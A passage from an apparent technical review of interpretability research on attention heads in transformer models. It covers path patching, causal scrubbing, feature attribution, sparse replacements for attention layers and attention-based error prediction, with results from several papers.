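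The surviving shortcut is fragile. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model did well when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The near-perfect test score therefore hides two mechanisms, much as the circuits Rai and colleagues found on mixed data did.

The patching results still have gaps. In four-hop programs, Wu and colleagues could not trace the value past the second right-hand side, although the model still answered correctly. The value must reach the colon, perhaps through several positions at once. The model also handled chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first lines. If every hop needed its own layer from layer 6 onward, the model would run out of layers long before the 13th hop. It may resolve several links in parallel, or these programs may be easier to guess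 because a 13-hop chain leaves only three of the usual 16 assignments for distractors.

### Testing the standard account of induction heads

In the simple account of induction heads, the query comes directly from the current token, the copied value comes directly from the attended token, and the key comes from a previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer.

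Their version of path patching gives every path through the model its own copy of the input. Paths that the hypothesis calls important receive the original text, and the others receive an unrelated one. If the hypothesis is right, the loss (the model's prediction error) on each token should stay the same. They scored a hypothesis as

proportion explained = 1 − E|L_H − L| / E|L_0 − L|

where L is the original loss, L_H is the loss under the hypothesis, and L_0 is the loss when every path through the two induction heads receives the unrelated text. A score of 100% means that the hypothesis reproduces the loss on every token, and 0% means that it does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

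| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 28.2% |
| Plus other first-layer heads reading the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for keys and queries | 55.2% |
| Plus the attended token's own effect on the keys of one head | 73.5% |

The simple account did much better when its parts were tested separately, with 64.1% for the values, 48.7% for the queries and 53.3% for the keys. The gain from including the last three tokens fits the correction Elhage and colleagues made to their original account.

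The final step was to look at individual tokens where the hypothesis failed, which were often names that had already appeared in the text. One of the two induction heads apparently also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, regardless of which tokens came before them. So a head that looks like an induction head on repeated text can perform a second function on ordinary text.

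Causal scrubbing is more general than path patching because it can also test the hypothesis that certain inputs are interchangeable for a component. It does this by swapping activations between those inputs, even inside the important part of the model. For induction heads in a two-layer model of the same design, the simple account recovered 35% of the loss difference and a refined one recovered 86%.

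These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the scrubbing experiment compared average losses on tokens chosen to suit induction. Improvements on some tokens can hide errors on others in an average. In one example text from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the original model expected "Folk" after the second "Newport", as in "Newport Folk Festival", but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on that word.

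The scrubbing experiment also found that three first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. In this model, a first-layer head copies exactly the same vector from every occurrence of a token, so attending to an earlier copy gives it no new information, even though it can look that way on an attention map. Treating these heads as if they always attended to the current token raised the score for the queries from 87% to 97%.

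### Gates in keys and queries

Path patching can also separate the reasons a head attends where it does. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with two heads per layer on a working-memory task. The input is a series of entries, each with an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), one of two registers and a symbol. For each entry, the model has to predict whether the symbol matches the one currently stored in that register.

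The attention map is fairly clear. Second-layer heads put 70.2% of their attention on the entry last stored in the relevant register. However, it doesn't show what makes them choose that entry, so Traylor and colleagues patched the connections from the first-layer heads to the second layer's keys and queries separately:

- When they changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys of the stored entry, attention moved away from it in every test. The keys act as an input gate, which controls what is available later.
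- When they changed the register in the query, attention moved to the entry stored in the other register, and the model compared the symbol with that one. The query acts as an output gate, which controls what the model retrieves.
- When they changed the instruction or the symbol in the query, attention stayed where it was. This null result is useful because it rules out a different strategy, in which the head would search for the symbol itself.

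Five of the 20 models trained next were perfectly accurate, and the other 15 were between 94% and 99.99% accurate. Three of the perfect models soon passed both gating tests every time, but many of the others did badly, with scores as low as 49%. Accurate models can therefore use different mechanisms. But failing the tests doesn't prove that a model has no gates, since it may keep the same information where the patch didn't reach.

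### A pointer spread over several tokens

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) describes a case in which patching one token at a time misses the route altogether. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about images. Each image has four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?"

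They patched activations from a source run into a target run with a different image and question, choosing the pairs so that the answer would reveal what the patch had moved. At the colon where the model answers, they found:

| Layers | Answer after the patch | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | The target's own letter, in at least 99.6% of cases | Nothing that changes the answer |
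| 23–29 | The target's letter in the panel the source run needed, in up to 78.6% | A pointer to a panel |
| 30 and above | The source's letter, in at least 95% | The letter itself |

The model first computes this pointer at the word for the shape, "star". But when Gandikota and colleagues patched any single token between that word and the colon, the answer never changed. One might conclude from these results alone that no pointer passes between the two positions.

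They found the route by simultaneously patching the values that heads at the colon read from all earlier tokens. Doing this for 16 heads, which they call relay heads, moved the pointer in 87.5% of cases. Patching only the values these heads read from the shape word moved it in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% for the question mark and at most 0.2% for any other token.

The pointer is also spread over layers. Patching the whole vector at the shape word worked best at layer 20, where it moved the pointer in 36.1% of cases. By that layer, some relay heads had already read the pointer, and some of the heads that build it had not yet run. Patching the outputs of 16 of these builder heads, in layers 15 to 21, moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases.

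Gandikota and colleagues tested the connection between the two groups in both directions. They gave the relay heads in an otherwise unchanged run the shape word's values from a run with a patched pointer, and the answer followed the patched pointer in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. The two results together are much better evidence for the route than either alone.

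A third group, the gaze heads, uses the pointer to read the letter from the image. Earlier work had selected such heads by where they attend. Patching the queries of the top 100 heads from that selection moved the answer to the right panel in 64.2% of cases, while using 32 heads selected by patching did so in 74.0%. The top 100 included 23 of these 32 heads, so attention was a reasonable guide to candidates. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller set, because it was chosen on this task and the larger one on comic images.

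### When one head covers for another

Blocking the gaze heads from attending to the image left 88.2% of answers unchanged, because the tokens between the shape word and the colon also carried information about the letter. Blocking both sources left only 2.6% unchanged.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares such arrangements to logic gates. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so noising can miss both, but restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. An AND gate needs both inputs, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

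Chen and colleagues therefore combine both directions in their search for circuits. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates they found on indirect object identification almost always connected components with the same function, while AND gates tended to connect those with different functions. Removing the circuits found this way damaged the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The new circuits weren't noticeably better at reproducing the model's behaviour by themselves, since one branch of an OR gate is enough for that.

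Path patching has the same limitation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority explains the output perfectly. With five components, a hypothesis that includes only three would score 100% even though all five take part.

Redundancy can also arise when the same information reaches the model by two routes. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied prompts such as "The Chief Executive Officer (", which GPT-2 small completes with "CEO". To find the next letter, the model uses the previous initial, which it can get either from the previous word or from the letter it has just written. When the researchers changed only the previous words, patching heads one at a time produced small effects spread over many heads, because the letter already written still supplied the previous initial.

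In other cases, a backup becomes active only after the original component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how a later attention layer can take over from an earlier one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the replacement restored about 70% of the lost effect in that work. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the right answer's logit lowers it by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B. Since the repair is imperfect, a small effect usually remains, but a measure such as accuracy may miss it.

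*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains some of this compensation in indirect object identification. Normally, a few heads copy the right name to the output. When these heads are removed, backup heads attend to that name more and add to its logit, while heads that normally suppress the name attend to it less. The intact model's attention maps can't show this because the maps change after the intervention.

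Testing heads in combination would reveal such backups, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new kinds of prompts and control patches on unrelated activations. A proposed circuit is much more convincing if restoring it brings the behaviour back and removing it destroys the behaviour.

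### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal vectors. It doesn't change what the model computes, so even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that the model uses that information.

Suppose the vector at the output position of a lookup model has two components, one containing the addressed bit and the other containing the bit in cell 0. The last layer reads only the first component. A probe can recover cell 0's bit every time, but swapping the second component between inputs never changes the answer.

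Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a related mismatch in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that both interpret and generate images. They used text-only tasks and removed a direction v from the residual stream by replacing each vector h with

h − α(h·v)v

Here v is a direction of length 1, and α sets how much of it to remove. Removing a direction derived from image generation lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on logic tasks in BAGEL, and by 8.0 points more in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions from that pathway did not selectively damage spatial reasoning.

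Zhang and colleagues conclude that this second pathway encodes spatial information but cannot be used to control spatial reasoning. This does not show that the model never uses the information. Removing the pathway's main direction damaged performance broadly, so spatial information may be mixed with other things the model needs.

A failed probe can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each program line. At the best layer, the probes recovered the right value for only 30.9% of the assigned variables and the complete set for 8.9% of lines. Yet patching had traced individual values through the same model. The model apparently moves the relevant values along the chain without storing a full list at the end of each line, where the probes were applied.

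Wu and colleagues made probes more useful by combining them with patching. They trained classifiers on the right-hand sides of assignments and used them to select 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Then they swapped only those directions between programs. The swap had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names, so the model uses the information in these directions.

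## How readable are attention heads in large language models?

Patching can test an idea about what a head does, but for most heads in a large model nobody has an idea to test, so browsing attention maps is still a natural place to start. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) browsed the attention maps of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Their tool, also called HeadVis, shows a head's attention on many ordinary texts instead of on prompts written for one task. They describe four heads, chosen as instructive examples and not at random, so their results don't show what share of heads is readable.

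### Attention scores as sums over features

An attention map shows where a head attends but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out, which HeadVis also uses. It relies on features, which are directions in the residual stream that are active for a recognisable kind of content, such as place names. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these directions. It is a small network that reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

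x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) v_a + error

Here v_a is the direction of feature a, and f_a(i) is how active it is at position i. A head's score is a product of one vector at the query position and one at the key position, so it splits into a term for every pair of features:

s_ij = (1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (W_Q v_a)·(W_K v_b) + terms with the errors

This is QK attribution. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a head attends from a word at the end of a line of verse to an earlier line break. The activity of each feature is in brackets, and the link is how strongly the head's matrices connect the two features:

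| Query feature | Key feature | Link | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound at line end (2) | Line break after an "ee" sound (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "ee" sound at line end (2) | Line break (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Poem (1) | Line break after an "ee" sound (3) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Poem (1) | Line break (1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score is 4.1. A line break after some other sound would score 0.5, so it would get about 1/37 as much attention weight. The first row accounts for most of that difference, so it is the best short explanation of why the head prefers this line break.

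OV attribution does the same for the output. The amount of feature c that the head writes at position i, using what it copies from position j, is

α_ij Σ_b f_b(j) v_c·(W_O W_V v_b)

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find which of those positions matter most. The error terms can also be large, and in a multiple-choice example they hid most of how the model had worked out which option was right.

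Kamath and colleagues tested some attributions by intervention. In one prompt, Haiku 3.5 reads about "Aunt Sally" and later has to complete "Aunt". The important heads respond to names in general and, more specifically, to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of these heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads, the model predicted other common aunts' names instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

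They also found heads that check whether two things fit together. When the model has to say whether a banana is a given colour, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the colour is right, and another does so if it is wrong. When the colour was yellow, replacing the "yellow" features in the queries with "red" ones changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

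### Three heads, from clear to vague

The easiest of the four HeadVis heads to read is a variant of an induction head, which normally continues repeated text. In the early layers of Haiku 3.5, such heads mostly match identical tokens, but in the middle layers they match more loosely. One attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier, so the head can't be matching identical tokens. QK attribution shows that it matches the vowel sound, and OV attribution shows that it copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

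The second head was already known to help calculate the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. So a map from one task would have given an accurate but very incomplete picture of this head.

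The head's clearest behaviour was its attention to years, and the attributions suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986, a cut-off that neither the maps nor the attributions had suggested.

The third head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, according to earlier work. None of the texts on which it is most active contains such a question, and its attention maps give only a vague idea of what it does. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs don't help either, because each forms a single cloud.

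Feature attributions give a better idea of what the head does. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, it seems to match content marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce it. The features differ between settings and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the head has one general function. They aren't sure, because they examined only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

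### The item that doesn't belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head picks out things that don't belong together, so they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

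The head seems to do this by giving a country's own cities low scores. In the residual stream, the average cosine similarity between a country's vector and those of its cities is 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The foreign city gets more weight mainly because the country's own cities score so low, an effect that is easy to miss if you examine one query and one key at a time.

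On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. On the map this looks like noise, but the attributions suggest the following explanation:

1. The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, appears before "a".
2. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a".
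3. The fourth head pairs the Ivory Coast feature in its query with the Zambian feature in its key, which raises the score.

The head is responding to Zambia, which an earlier layer has recorded at an unrelated word. This is K-composition, the same kind of link that connects the two heads in an induction circuit. It is also an example of the mixing problem, in which you can no longer tell from a column's label what a head reads there.

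When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the whole reason for the strong attention from "Ivory". These swaps test only the query. Removing what the earlier head writes at "a" would help test the rest of the explanation.

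### Replacing heads with smaller units

If one head can do three unrelated jobs, heads may be the wrong units to study. Several heads may also share one job, so that none of them makes sense alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. Three methods try to solve both problems by learning a large number of simpler units for each attention layer, only a few of which are active at a time:

| Method | Attention pattern behind a unit |
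|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Whatever mixture of the heads' maps produced it on that input |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed combination of the heads' maps |
| Low-rank sparse attention | A newly learned map, which a group of units shares |

**Attention-output SAEs** reconstruct the combined output of all heads in a layer as a sum of a few features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small and judged about 80% of a sample of features interpretable. Each feature's direction has one part per head, so the lengths of these parts show roughly which heads write the feature.

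This helped them distinguish two seemingly redundant induction heads in layer 5. The features suggested that one head needs a longer repeated sequence than the other, and the attention weights confirmed it. When the researchers changed real examples so that only one token before the target matched, instead of at least two, the first head's attention to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second's stayed at 0.43. However, these SAEs can't explain why a head attends where it does, since they start from what it has already copied.

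**Multi-token transcoders** learn both what moves and which heads move it. As Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*, a transcoder first calculates how active each feature is at every position. It then moves these activations with a pattern specific to the feature:

A_feature = Σ_h λ_h A_h

A_h is the map of head h in the original model, and λ_h is a learned weight, which can be negative. Finally, the transcoder turns the moved activations back into vectors. In an 18-layer model, one feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features more often linked unrelated tokens. They took this as moderate evidence of superposition. But the method uses the original maps,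 so it also doesn't explain how the model forms them.

**Low-rank sparse attention**, or Lorsa, replaces the whole layer with many small heads that learn their own maps. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at each token. Each small head copies a single number v_j from position j and writes it in a single direction, so its activation is

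z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The terms α_ij v_j show exactly how much each position contributes, which an ordinary attention map can't do because it leaves out the copied vectors v_j. For the sum 36 + 62, three of the small heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three.

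To achieve this readability, Lorsa needs eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces, and most of its heads are inactive. In the Llama version, each group of 128 heads also shares queries and keys, so the heads within a group aren't fully independent. In an automated test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, winning six of 24 comparisons, losing three and tying 15.

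### What the new units still miss

Luger and colleagues name four obstacles to a full account of attention: nobody knows what its natural units look like, one head can perform several functions, several heads may share one function, and a single function may need many dimensions. The three methods mainly address the second and third obstacles.

The fourth is a problem because all three methods make each unit write in only one direction. Copying tokens requires many directions, one for each kind of token, so the methods split a copying head into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate induction features for particular tokens, such as "board", and He and colleagues found separate units for "you", "ve" and surnames. Each unit is readable, but the simple rule they share (copy whatever followed this token last time) is easier to see in the original head.

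The QK side is even harder to read. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention maps from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features, but couldn't match the original maps well with a small number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more didn't improve it. He et al. also found that performance dropped when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions. A possible compromise is to split the space of queries and keys into parts with several dimensions each. Lee, Belinkov et al. did this in large language models (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026) and found readable parts for categories of meaning and for binding related items together.

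Researchers disagree about how common attention superposition is. About 25% of Lorsa's units are spread over several original heads, according to He and colleagues. But Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model, because they count only behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are combined. Lorsa's unit for "you" doesn't qualify, since both of the heads it is split between are recognisable induction heads.

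*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) used a method that splits a model's parameters instead of its activations. The attention components it found were interpretable and usually spanned several heads. One behaviour it examined, attention to the previous token, is often readable in a single head too, so a component that spans several heads may still be readable in one of them.

### Is size to blame?

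Attention heads can have several jobs even in a small model. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate relies on human judgement of a few features per head, but they confirmed one case directly. Removing that head damaged two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses, more than removing any other head in its layer. Larger models do take more work to read because they have more heads, and a common view is that their size is what makes attention opaque. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), for instance, points to the thousands of heads in a model with 70 billion parameters.

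Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, most important first, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage on each task:

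| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that the attention design matters more than the parameter count. The difference between the families is striking, but they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of the attention design would require two models identical in every other respect.

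The count may also make Qwen2.5 look more concentrated than it is. Disabling one key-value head affects all six or seven query heads that share it, and the 1.5B model has 56 key-value heads, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 ordinary heads. If every removal in Qwen2.5 disabled a whole key-value head, the induction circuit would take up 6 of 56 units, or 11%, compared with 22 of 384, or 6%, in Pythia. Pythia's induction circuit would then be the more concentrated one, though Qwen2.5 would still be far more concentrated on factual recall.

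In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first attention layer. Removing a head this early could damage nearly everything the model does, without revealing a circuit for facts. Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer as a control, but removing the first-layer head and testing the model on unrelated tasks would have been more informative.

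Comparisons within each model family avoid most of these problems and give little support to the idea that size alone spreads circuits out. Pythia-6.9B needs more removals than Pythia-1.4B on all three tasks, and nearly twice as many on factual recall. But it has 1,024 heads instead of 384, so its circuits are still a smaller share of the model. In Qwen2.5, the count is the same at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These counts don't measure readability directly, because a task can depend on a single head whose attention map nobody understands.

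### Training and designing for readability

If size isn't decisive, researchers should be able to make attention clearer without shrinking the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes doing this by further training an existing model with a penalty on attention connections. In its example of two-digit addition, the original and sparse models both get the right answer, but only the sparse model's circuit is easy to follow.

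In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) designed attention heads to be readable. A sigmoid function in each head maps every component of the value vector to between 0 and 1, so that the component can act as a detector for some feature. During training, one penalty pushes the detectors to be mostly off, and a second pushes them away from intermediate values. The first penalty only works with the sigmoid, because without it the model could satisfy the penalty by shrinking its value vectors and enlarging W_O to compensate, which would leave the head's output unchanged.

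Oskin first tried restricting the heads' output by tying it to the vocabulary so that it could be read as words. This failed because the heads learned to output the same general word frequencies whatever the text was. The later designs restrict only what a head detects and leave its output free.

In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, between 38% and 62% of the value components became selective, depending on the design and penalties. Oskin defines selective components as those that vary with the text and are close to 0 or 1 more than half the time. Their share rose with depth and reached 70 to 95% in the deeper half of the models. Some components in layer 6 responded to abstract concepts, others to groups of people or to the ends of clauses. The models performed close to an ordinary model on standard tests, although each design was trained only once.

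Oskin's result seems to contradict other findings on depth. By Kissane and colleagues' figures, an average of 89% of sampled features were interpretable in the first six layers of GPT-2 small and 71% in the last six. Lorsa's automated scores also fall with depth, and in Haiku 3.5 the attention maps of early heads are easier to read than those of middle-layer heads. But Oskin measured the components of value vectors and left the queries, keys and softmax unchanged, so the deep heads' attention maps may be no clearer than usual. Also, only about half of the selective components had a clear interpretation. Oskin's result still shows that design can change how readable the OV side is at a given depth, which is a reason not to assume that adding layers automatically causes opacity.

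### Predicting errors from attention maps

Attention maps can contain useful information even when people can't read them. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated maps as images. They took maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts. They then grouped each head's maps by similarity and trained a classifier to predict from the groups alone whether StarCoder2's next token would be right.

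The classifier was correct 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%. It did best at predicting whether a line of code should end, and reached only 55 to 60% on names and text strings. All inputs were Java code with 256 tokens, so we can't infer from this result how well the method works on ordinary language or long contexts. But the result shows that attention maps in models with up to 15 billion parameters aren't just noise.

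But a classifier can succeed without anyone learning why the model made an error. For example, it might have learned which maps occur with difficult code, in which case changing those maps wouldn't fix the answers. Katzy and colleagues say that their method finds patterns but does not reveal mechanisms.

Their intervention supports this caution. They switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier and tested the model on 1,000 predictions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. In the best case, the number of right answers rose by 271. But switching off a small number of heads helped whether the classifier had linked them to right answers or to wrong ones. If the classifier's weights explained what the heads do, switching off those linked to right answers should have hurt. Switching off several hundred heads made the model fail completely.

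*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) presents a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The detector's only input is the amount of attention going to sinks. It relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, although it never received those vectors. The maps help to predict hallucinations here, but at least part of the explanation probably lies in what the heads copy.

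A sharp attention map isn't a sign of a correct answer either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measured how far attention is from uniform and found that the distance tends to be larger when the answer is wrong. The signal comes from a few heads, and it is still unclear how they relate to the errors.
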